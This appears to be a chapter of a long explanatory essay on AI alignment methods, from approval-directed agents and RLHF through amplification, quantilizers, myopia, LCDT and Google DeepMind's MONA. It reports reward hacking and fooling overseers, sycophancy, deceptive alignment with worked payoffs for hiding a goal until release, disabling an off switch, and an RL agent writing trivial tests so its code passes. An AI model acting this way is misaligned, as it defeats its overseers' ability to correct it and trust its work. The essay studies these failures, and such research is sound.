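In 2022 Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking described earlier, argued that this kind of design sets the agent against its judge. He imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgement, he benefits from any trick that makes idleness look like effort, whereas if he cares about the work itself, he has no use for such tricks.

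Turner thought the problem was mild when the agent had few options and became serious as the options multiplied. Suppose one possible action in a million would fool the overseer into giving it a top rating. An agent choosing among ten actions has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of having such an action available. An agent writing three paragraphs of advice may have a billion candidates, about a thousand of which would fool the overseer. If it reliably finds the highest-rated candidate, it will probably choose one of those.

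Christiano had anticipated part of this. In *Abstract approval-direction* he noted that an agent trained on real ratings has an incentive to propose actions whose mere description distorts the overseer's judgement, and that some researchers thought this ruled out the approach. He replied in the 2014 essay that an agent whose internal decisions were approval-directed wouldn't look for the overseer's errors, because the overseer wouldn't approve of that.

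This reply has some merit. An overseer who can't spot the flaw in a polished argument might still reject an earlier step in producing it, such as listing the claims the overseer finds hardest to doubt. But the overseer can also misjudge steps, and the agent must be built so that its steps can be judged. A network trained by gradient descent only on ratings of its final output has no such steps, so Turner's objection still applies to it.

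Turner preferred agents that value the intended goal directly, like a boy who cares about his work. One critic replied that this would also depend on the overseer's judgement. If a trainer who wants an AI to value diamonds sometimes rewards it for a picture of one, the AI may come to value pictures. They disagreed about whether it is harder to build a judge that a clever agent can't fool or a training process that instils the intended values, and the exchange produced no experiment that could settle the question.

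Turner's argument concerns an agent that aims for high ratings when it acts. He noted that developers can use ratings during training without producing such an agent, because a system's reward need not become its goal.

### From approval to RLHF

In 2017 Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind put human judgement into deep RL. Their method, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side:

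1. A policy acts in a simulated robot body or an Atari video game, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of its predicted rewards.
2. People watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better clip. They usually took three to five seconds.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and supplies the rewards for the policy.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. If the numbers add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

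$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of 2 and 1, it predicts about a 73 percent chance that a person will prefer the first. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the choices people made. After 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary RL with the true reward on simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, which have no obvious reward formula.

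When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Its reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, so the overseer had to keep judging as the policy changed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another failure, in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. The robot could learn this behavior without any concept of a judge, just as a model can learn to give long-winded answers.

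OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained the model directly on those examples. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used RL to train the language model to score well on it. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to answers from GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They also preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When answering from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

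RLHF kept the human judge and the learned prediction of that judge's verdict. Most of the rest changed:

| | 2014 proposal | 2017 experiments | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer judges | Each action | Pairs of short clips | Several answers to one prompt |
| Time for judgement | Hours or more, mostly imagined | Three to five seconds | As long as a contractor takes to read and rank |
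| Use of the rating | Choosing each action | Training the policy | Training the policy |
| How far ahead rewards count | The single action | The whole run | One answer |
| Internal decisions | Approval-directed as well | Whatever training produces | Whatever training produces |

The 2017 systems learned to act now for predicted rewards later, so they were goal-seekers in the ordinary sense. InstructGPT is closer to the proposal in this respect because an episode ends with its answer, so training doesn't reward it for what the reader does next. Agents that work through many steps lose this advantage if developers reward them for the final result. MONA, a method that David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed with Filan (2025), goes back to having an overseer approve individual steps.

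Even InstructGPT lacks two parts of the original safety argument, since the judge doesn't reflect for long and nobody approves the model's internal decisions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their training aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. RLHF can produce it from a small bias in the ratings. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 55 percent of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The formula above then gives the agreeable answer a score about 0.2 higher. A model trained with RL to maximise this score will tend towards agreeing every time, not just 55 percent of the time. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for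 moving too far from the original model, but the penalty doesn't remove the pressure to agree.

An overseer who had spent a few hours checking the facts would have rated the agreeable answer lower. To that extent, sycophancy results from hurried judgement and isn't evidence against Christiano's original rule. But more time wouldn't help if the overseer enjoys the flattery, and the person judging a chatbot's answers is often the one being flattered.

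In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The failure was graceful in Christiano's sense, since people noticed it and OpenAI reversed it. But the update had done well in trials with users before its release, and subtler flattery might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

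Companies still train models on human approval as well as on answers that a program can check. Flattery doesn't affect a program that checks a proof, but many of the questions people ask chatbots have no such check.

### Christiano's later account

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), published two months after the launch of ChatGPT, explains why Christiano worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the model to take highly rated actions. He had expected simple versions to run into trouble and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to respond.

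He built the simple version anyway because he wanted to work on the remedies. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong with it later. The remedies he had in mind, such as using AI assistants to help the judges, also needed a system that could learn from expensive judgements. In 2023 he still thought it was difficult to work on harder problems before someone had implemented the basic solution.

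Critics told Christiano that RLHF had hastened dangerous AI by making AI more useful and profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra 10 billion dollars of investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano answered that a chatbot trained on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect, because the public was surprised by how far language models had already come. He estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The dispute bears on why RLHF spread while the rest of the 2014 proposal didn't. Companies had a commercial reason to adopt human ratings, since users preferred the results. Long reflection would have added cost, and nobody had a working method for approving a neural network's internal decisions, so even a developer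 with no rivals couldn't have adopted that part.

In the 2023 post Christiano did not claim that RLHF keeps a system from acquiring goals. He considered it an open empirical question whether a model would learn to behave well in training while planning to act differently. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but didn't justify 90 percent confidence. He also doubted that RLHF is less safe than training a model to imitate people when the resulting models are equally useful. He suspected the differences were small and said researchers would have to measure them.

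## Imitating people

An approval-directed agent looks for the action its overseer would rate highest, so it may find one that merely fools the overseer. Imitation learning avoids that search by training the system to do what a human demonstrator would do in its place. This objective doesn't favour actions the demonstrator wouldn't take.

Christiano set out the safety case in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. If an AI copies you, you can be quite confident that it won't make an elaborate plan to take over the world, unless you would do that in its position. Nobody has to write down the right goal or list everything the AI must avoid. In the two-step example, a conscientious person doing the system's job would leave the off switch alone, so an accurate copy of that person would too.

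People pursue goals, so an AI that imitates a person will often behave as if it had goals. But it chooses its outputs for their similarity to the person's behaviour, not for their effects. Its safety therefore depends on the person's character and the accuracy of the imitation. This argument covers only one decision at a time, so it doesn't show that a million fast copies of a trustworthy clerk would be safe, since together they would have powers that no clerk has had.

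Imitation was already common when alignment researchers took it up. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. Pretraining a language model applies the same method to a large part of everything people have written.

One weakness of the method is that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine usually can't copy a person exactly, and the closest copy it can manage may be useless. Christiano gave the example of a robot learning to stack blocks from a person. Suppose the person stacks the blocks nine times in ten and otherwise leaves them alone, while the robot's attempts always end in a heap that the person would never make. The robot can then look most like the person by never touching the blocks.

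The other weakness is that training a system to imitate a person does not train it to surpass that person, though the system may be faster and cheaper. In the board game Go, programs that learned by playing against themselves overtook those trained on human games.

### Amplification

Christiano's answer was to imitate a person who has help. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network, a job too large for one person to do or even to judge. A person can still divide it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, then keep dividing until the pieces are as small as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that people can split a large task into clear parts and do the smallest parts themselves.

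Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training procedure. Call the person H and the AI X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question, puts a series of smaller questions to copies of X, and combines the replies into an answer. The computer records each of H's decisions.
2. A second model learns to predict those decisions, meaning which smaller questions H asks and how H combines the replies.
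3. This model stands in for H and, with the help of X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on the resulting questions and answers, learning to give the same answers directly, without the intermediate steps.

At first X answers at random and H can manage only the easy questions alone. X learns to copy those easy answers. H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, X learns to copy the new answers, and so on. If Amplify(X) stands for H working with copies of X, each round aims at

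$$X_{\text{next}} \approx \text{Amplify}(X_{\text{now}})$$

One of the test problems resembles tracking a card through repeated shuffles of a 64-card deck, where every shuffle rearranges the deck in the same way. To find where a card ends up after 64 shuffles, H can ask X where it is after 32, then ask where a card starting from that position would be after 32 more. H only needs to know how to halve the problem. Going from one shuffle to 64 takes six doublings, and by the end X answers the full question directly.

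Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five problems of this sort, including finding the shortest path through a network of points. X learned almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples, whereas amplification took tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. The experiments showed that the loop can run stably. But a short computer program played the part of H throughout, so, as the three researchers acknowledged, the experiments did not test whether people can divide real problems in this way.

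### The limit of the process

If the training worked perfectly and went on forever, X would answer every question as H would with X's help. Christiano named this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of assistants, each of whom is a perfect copy of that person with assistants of the same kind. If everyone consults three assistants and the tree stops after ten levels of assistants, one question involves 88,573 people. Christiano thought of HCH as a way to define a person's considered judgement precisely, and his approval-directed agents also needed such a definition.

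In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), examined two plans for approaching this limit by imitation. He asked whether each plan's training target was safe, whether training would produce a system that aimed at it, and whether the result could compete with other AI.

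HCH looked like a promising target to him because it consists entirely of people whose conduct developers can influence. But he worried that some of the people might behave badly, and that ideas might spread through the tree because they were catchy rather than true.

Hubinger was less sure that training would produce a system that really aims at HCH. In the first plan, a person assisted by the previous version of the AI inspects each new version for deception, using tools that examine the network's internal calculations. In the second, the inspector's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is added to the training penalty, to steer training away from dangerous versions rather than only detect them. The inspector is always at least as strong as the team the AI learned to copy. Hubinger warned that this might not be enough, because the AI could become stronger than that team by finding shorter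 ways to its answers, and hiding a deception may be easier than detecting one.

### Quantilizers

Amplification strengthens the person whom the AI copies. Jessica Taylor, also at MIRI, proposed copying ordinary people but keeping only their better actions. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do in a given situation, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by a utility function, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the best action it can find.

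Keeping only the fraction q and then making the probabilities add up to 1 again means dividing each remaining probability by q. Let D(a) be the chance that the person takes action a, and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer does. Let c(a) be the harm that a causes, which is never below zero. Then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad\text{and so}\quad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

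Expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the person had acted. The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of when writing the utility function.

The earlier example of the agent writing advice shows the bound at work. If its billion candidates, a thousand of them tricks, are all equally likely, the chances are:

| How the agent chooses | Candidates it draws from | Chance of a trick |
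|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Always the top rating | The few at the top | Close to certain |

A quantilizer is only modestly more capable than the person it imitates. With q = 0.01, it draws from the best hundredth of the person's actions, which is roughly like letting the person try a hundred times and keeping a good attempt. If the person would find a cure for a disease once in a trillion tries, this quantilizer will almost never find it.

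MIRI's *New paper* (2015) also lists weaknesses that Taylor identified. Quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. If one in ten of a person's normal decisions does serious harm, a bound of 100 times that rate guarantees nothing. Quantilizers also do badly over repeated decisions, because the increases in risk can multiply. With q = 0.1, two choices can make a harmful combination 100 times as likely, and ten choices can make it 10 billion times as likely.

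*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea in three simple simulated environments where the AI's score differed from what the designer wanted. For instance, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when its designer wanted it to travel. Ryan Carey, who had told Christiano that sampling from human actions is safer than searching for the best one, compared quantilizers, trained on the better-scoring human demonstrations, with pure imitation and RL.

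RL earned high scores in all three environments but did badly at the real task. The hopping robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than RL in all three, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, where q was 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Carey also proved that the bound is useful only if the faulty score errs by overrating actions. If it can also underrate them without limit, only imitation has any guarantee. So the safest setting in theory was often imitation, which brings back the problem of an AI that can do no more than the person it copies.

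### Small errors and hidden planners

An imitator can also fall short of the person it copies, since small errors build up over long tasks. Suppose a copy of a driver has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, but its first mistake takes it somewhere the driver never went, where it has no example to follow and keeps making mistakes. Over 100 steps it will make about 37 mistakes on average, instead of one. Developers can reduce the problem by asking the demonstrator what to do in the places the copy reaches. Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they kept updating their model of H as X's replies changed. Each round of amplification also adds errors, because X learns from answers that earlier, imperfect versions of X helped to write.

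A more worrying possibility than these failures of competence is that a very accurate copy contains a planner. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a network that predicts them well may have to plan too. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that training which favours simple explanations should recover something like the process behind human judgement, including planning. A network that planned only as well as a human would be no worse than the human. The danger is that it could learn a cleaner and more powerful planner than any person has, because a general method of planning may be simpler to represent than the human version with its quirks.

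In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter answered this argument and five others, most of them from Yudkowsky, Christiano, Branwen and Hubinger. They started from the fact that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, and an imitator that got there would be safe. Anyone who predicts extinction from such a system therefore has to show that every step leading to it is plausible.

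In familiar situations, the training penalty discourages an imitator from outperforming the people it imitates. Suppose chess players find a brilliant move 5 percent of the time and play an ordinary one otherwise. Under the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, an imitator that predicts these proportions has an average penalty of about 0.2, while one that gives the brilliant move a 99 percent probability has an average penalty of about 4.4. Training would quickly remove this excess skill from the imitator's behaviour, but not necessarily its ability to find the move, and the penalty doesn't constrain what the imitator does in situations that never arise in training. Cohen and Hutter's starting point also applies to imitating people, but it is less reassuring about imitating a large team of people and AIs, because nobody has seen such a team at work.

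### Can people break hard tasks into pieces?

Amplification works only if hard tasks can be broken into smaller ones, an assumption that researchers call factored cognition. Hubinger noted that if some problems require an insight that a tree of people dividing up the work cannot reproduce, imitating the tree won't solve them.

Ought (2020), a non-profit set up to study such questions, tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one piece. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert picked quotations to rebut each step. At least four judges, who had not read the review, rated each step without seeing the other steps, and the claim passed only if every step did.

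The analysis covered 49 claims, about half of them true. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it chose the settings that accepted the most true ones while keeping at least 80 percent of accepted claims true:

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8 percent | 100 percent | 55 percent |
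| The claim and quotations | 36 percent | 82 percent | 65 percent |
| Smaller claims as well | 42 percent | 91 percent | 69 percent |

Splitting the argument helped, but Ought chose the settings behind this result after seeing the data. Under another reasonable choice, the fullest arguments led to correct verdicts only 59 percent of the time. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the experiment couldn't show whether the extra layer of claims made a real difference.

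One false claim that judges accepted was that a film features high-school activists. The reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" in the supporting quotations, and the evidence that they were older was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could capture it. Some true claims about a reviewer's admiration failed for the same reason, since the admiration came across in whole paragraphs and not in any one sentence. Sound arguments also fail more often as they get longer, because every step must pass. If judges accept 90 percent of sound steps, a sound four-step argument passes only 66 percent of the time.

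Ought hoped that larger trees and better instructions would fix much of this. The results show that people lose information when they cut a text into pieces, even a one-page film review. They don't refute factored cognition, since the trees had about five steps, while Christiano imagined thousands.

A later project at OpenAI had more success with summarising whole books, a task that divides naturally into parts. In 2021 a team trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise passages and then summarise the summaries, and people judged the model's work at each level. The final summaries were as good as human ones for about one book in twenty.

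### From copying answers to scoring them

That system learned partly from human comparisons, so it was no longer a pure imitator. Christiano and colleagues had used imitation in their 2018 experiments, but they already suspected that in many important applications they would instead train the AI to give answers that the person and the AI's copies scored highly.

Christiano and Ought both moved from imitation toward having a judge score X's attempts, which Hubinger's overview calls approval-based amplification. The clumsy robot helps explain why. In each round of amplification, X has to copy a team stronger than itself, and eventually it won't be able to. A judge can still tell X which of its own attempts is better, and X can improve from there. Scoring also made experiments with people easier, because judging one step of an argument takes less work than carrying out a whole tree of questions.

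The change gave up most of the safety argument for imitation. An AI trained for high scores is again under pressure to find answers that look good to the judge. The hope is that a judge with many AI assistants will be hard to fool. Christiano accepted this partly because he wanted his methods to keep pace with rivals, and imitation alone might have produced a weaker AI. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary he endorsed, describes the aim as building assistants that are competitive with unaligned AI and only try to help their operators.

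Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant that runs language models through a series of steps that users can inspect. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, then left to found the Alignment Research Center. He still directs it, according to *Paul Christiano*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. At OpenAI, imitation became the first stage of a longer process that ended with RL, as with InstructGPT.

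## Myopia, or training for the next step only

A system scored by a judge can gain by fooling the judge, and the tricks it prepares several steps ahead are the hardest to catch. From about 2019, alignment researchers asked whether training could remove the incentive to prepare such tricks by making the system myopic, so that it optimises only for the present step or episode. Pretraining already scores language models this way, since the penalty for each prediction depends only on the next token. They wanted to know whether developers could do the same for a system that takes actions, and what they would lose by doing so.

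### Deceptive alignment

Researchers worried most about a plan they call deceptive alignment. A system that has ended up with a goal its developers don't want understands that it is in training, and that training will change it if it acts on that goal. So it behaves as the developers wish until they release it, and then pursues the goal. Ordinary testing doesn't help much, because a system that is waiting for release gives the same answers as one that shares the developers' aims.

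A system has reason to delay pursuing a bad goal only if it cares about later episodes. Suppose it can either pursue the goal today, which is worth 1 to it, after which the developers notice and retrain it, or behave well for 30 episodes and get something worth 100 after its release. If it discounts each episode by a factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 100 × 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2, so it waits. If it gives later episodes no weight, waiting is worth nothing and it acts today. Myopia leaves the bad goal in place but exposes it while the developers can still retrain the system.

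Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, described deception as giving up reward now for reward later. They wanted to combine myopia with imitation. An imitator that looks ahead might give a person a very simple plan, because the person would be easy to imitate while carrying it out. A myopic imitator has no reason to do that.

### Training and thinking

Standard RL is already myopic between episodes, because a reward in one episode doesn't count in another. But this doesn't determine the trained system's goals. A deceptive system earns full reward in every episode, so training doesn't correct it. Xu and Hubinger therefore distinguished myopic training from myopic cognition, in which a system doesn't weigh the future when it chooses. They thought myopic training might produce myopic cognition but couldn't guarantee it, and they admitted that nobody could yet define myopic cognition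 precisely.

One test for myopia uses a button that gives the system a reward of 1 in the current episode but reduces its reward by 10 in the next. Most training keeps episodes separate, so a system's concern for later ones stays hidden, but the button links them. A myopic system should press it every time. A system that holds back is giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive system does.

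The trouble is that a system with no interest in later episodes might still hold back. Xu and Hubinger found several routes to this:

- **Reasoning about its own copies.** The version of the system in each episode reasons much like the version before it. If all of them press, each collects 1 and suffers the 10 its predecessor caused, a total of −9. If none presses, each gets 0. A system that wants only today's reward can conclude that if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and so leave the button alone.
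- **Not knowing where it is.** Suppose pressing the button costs 10 to every version that runs after step 1,000, and the system can't tell which step it has reached. If p is the chance that it is past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10p, so it refrains once p is above 10 percent. In the same way, a system unsure whether it is in training or already released might behave well just in case.
- **Owing its existence to good behaviour.** A system might suspect that earlier versions let it exist only because they expected it to serve their aims, and so serve them at its own expense.
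- **Having the wrong goal.** A system can be perfectly myopic about the goal "do not press the button", or about doing well in training. Xu and Hubinger thought training was unlikely to arrive at such a goal, since it is more complicated than most things developers would train for.

Developers can also select for foresight by accident. If they train many copies of a model at once and keep those with the highest total reward over many episodes, they will tend to keep copies that give up a little reward in one episode to earn more in later ones, even though no single reward depended on later episodes.

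Xu and Hubinger suggested looking for a "dumb decision theory", a rule for making choices that would lead a system to betray its own copies, break its bargains and never doubt which copy it is. One reader felt a sense of doom about relying on this with machines more capable than people in other respects, and compared it to crocodile wrestling, where people can hold the animal's jaws shut because the muscles that open them are weak.

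### A decision rule that cuts off other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) is the most concrete attempt at such a rule. LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, modifies causal decision theory, which tells an agent to pick the action with the best effects. Before choosing, an LCDT agent cuts every link in its causal model from its own action to a later choice by any agent, including itself. It then treats those choices as things it can predict but not change.

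Suppose a system has to imitate a person on four questions. The first three are worth 1 point each and the last is worth 10. The person answers the last one by tossing a coin, unless the system got the first three wrong, in which case the person repeats the system's previous answer. A system that imitates honestly expects to score 3 + 5 = 8. A system that gets the first three wrong on purpose is certain to score 10, so under causal decision theory it should get them wrong. A lonely agent believes that nothing it does can affect the person's last answer, so it gets the first three right.

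A second problem models deceptive alignment directly. In its smallest version, the system passes one checkpoint in training and one after release, and can't tell which it is facing. If it misbehaves in training, it earns 1 and the developers stop it. If it behaves well in training, it is released, and misbehaving then earns 4. Always misbehaving earns 1, but misbehaving with probability 5/8 at each checkpoint earns about 1.56 on average, so a system that plans ahead will sometimes hide its intentions. A lonely agent assumes it can't influence the developers in training, so it sees only the payoff after release as depending on its choice. It therefore always misbehaves, and the developers catch it at the first checkpoint.

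A lonely agent is severely limited. It can't even ask someone to open a door, because it assumes the request will change nothing. If a person supplies its reward, it has no preference among its possible answers. Readers objected that it would also lose multi-step planning, since an agent carries out a long plan by influencing what it does later. It can recover some of that ability by predicting that its later self will continue what it starts. But then it can also begin building a factory today, expecting to finish it later, which is the kind of long-term plan that myopia was supposed to exclude.

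The rule also works only if the agent's model of the world marks people as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of muscles and nerves, there is no choice for the rule to cut off, and the agent is free to deceive. Even a developer with no rivals would have to close this gap in the safety argument. The post proposed using lonely agents only to simulate other systems, especially HCH, Christiano's ideal of a person assisted by copies of that person, because a simulator doesn't need to influence anyone.

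Hubinger was still hopeful about myopia that November. In the discussion of his post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), he defended it as a more natural target than obedience. He argued that people already knew how to build a myopic optimiser if performance didn't matter, but nobody knew how to build an obedient one at any level of ability.

But a commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* had already identified the main obstacle. The commenter thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to produce myopic thinking through rewards alone. Developers would have to inspect the system's internal calculations, and so would need to know what myopia looks like from the inside. By 2023, when Hubinger was writing about models that only predict, myopia had become a supporting argument. His main reason for thinking that training might avoid deception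 was that prediction is a simple goal, which training might find before a deceptive one. This change fits the obstacle the commenter described, which is one of principle and unrelated to speed or profit.

### Ngo's objections to myopic training

Myopic training, unlike myopic thinking, is easy to define. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what anyone would gain by it.

His first objection was that myopic training needn't change what the system learns to do. In the earlier two-step example, disabling the off switch raised the value of preparing from 2.16 to 2.7. An overseer who rated each first step by the reward it would eventually bring would give those same values as ratings. A system trained on them with no weight on the future would still learn to disable the switch. It would also have to think about the future as carefully as before, because the ratings depend on what happens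 later.

The conversion works in the other direction too. If M(s, a) is the overseer's rating of action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows, then the reward

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

leads an ordinary, far-sighted RL system to the same best behaviour. Say the overseer rates a first step at 5 and the best second step at 4, and γ is 0.5. The first reward is 5 − 2 = 3. The far-sighted system adds half of the later 4 and gets back to 5. So whatever safety there is must come from how the overseer arrives at the ratings.

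Ngo's second objection was that myopic training demands more of the overseer. When an agent sends an email in ordinary RL, the overseer can give it a reward of 0, then reward or penalise the agent once a reply shows whether the email was any good. In myopic training, the overseer has to rate the email immediately. If they waited for the reply, a chain of actions that left them with a false impression at the end would earn every action in the chain a good rating, which would restore the incentive to manipulate.

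Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that myopic training probably doesn't make a system think myopically. He defended it because a small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophe the best available policy, whereas a small mistake in ratings of single actions rarely does. In a well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles to collect points, and Shah pointed out that a person rating each move wouldn't have approved of the circling. The drawback is that somebody has to predict an action's long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to rate it. Shah wanted the overseer to make these predictions, with amplification to make the overseer stronger than the agent. Alex Turner added that a dangerous plan would need favourable ratings on many steps, each judged separately.

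Ngo didn't think the judgements were separate, because an overseer who approves of whatever seems likely to bring in more berries will, for the same reason, approve each step of a plan to seize all the berries. Shah answered that the overseer would notice the agent trying to take over the world and disapprove. By the end, both saw their disagreement as being about whether people can judge a step without forecasting its results. Shah thought people usually do, by habit and rules of thumb. Ngo doubted that this would work where the agent has to find strategies nobody has thought of, as in top-level Go, because in those cases people don't know how good a given move is.

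### MONA

Shah was later the senior researcher on a Google DeepMind project that tested the idea. In *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues optimized only one step ahead and relied on an overseer to look further ahead. They described Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar target and said they had made it precise enough for experiments.

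For a single choice in situation s_i, the ordinary RL objective becomes:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right] \right)$$

MONA removes the sum of later rewards and puts a forecast in its place:

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a) \right)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this estimate on what actually happens next. In practice, the developers split each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard RL algorithm on those steps.

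Farquhar and colleagues proved how this changes the system's incentives. They say an agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to the quantity it is maximising. An ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, because such a chain runs through each of them. The quantity a MONA agent maximises doesn't include later rewards or anything they affect, so it has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but not by preparing a trick for later.

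An agent might look after ten delivery vans. On the first day it takes one action, which earns no reward. On the second day it receives a reward of 1 for each van without a reported fault. It could service the oldest vans. It could reword the drivers' fault report form so that brake trouble no longer fits any of the boxes, which the overseer would see as harmless tidying. Or it could service the vans in an odd order, based on a pattern in the breakdowns that only the agent has noticed.

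| First action | Sound vans the overseer forecasts | Vans with no reported fault | Vans that are really sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service the oldest vans | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reword the form | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Service in the odd order | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Ordinary RL learns to reword the form, since that brings in 10. MONA learns to service the oldest vans, because that has the highest forecast, 6. The overseer doesn't have to discover the trick with the form, only to see no great benefit in it. But they see no great benefit in the odd order either, so the firm has six sound vans when it could have had nine. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and they thought such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

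The MONA paper also proves that the method can surpass imitation. If the overseer rates each action by the reward an expert would go on to collect after it, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, and with ideal ratings it does as well as any agent could. But in both proofs, doing well means collecting the measured reward. In the van example, an overseer who foresaw the reward of 10 and rated by it would approve the new form, which is Ngo's first objection. The protection therefore depends on the overseer rating actions by whether they will lead to what people want from the task.

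### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small settings they built to invite cheating. In each, ordinary RL and MONA received the same feedback, including a score for the first step. The only difference was that ordinary RL also used reward from later steps to train earlier ones.

In the test-writing task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a simple programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, with a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

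After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent was cheating. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote one that returned its input unchanged, along with ten copies of the same test, which used a list already in order. Later it wrote programs that always returned the same value. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each kind, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the agents had never seen.

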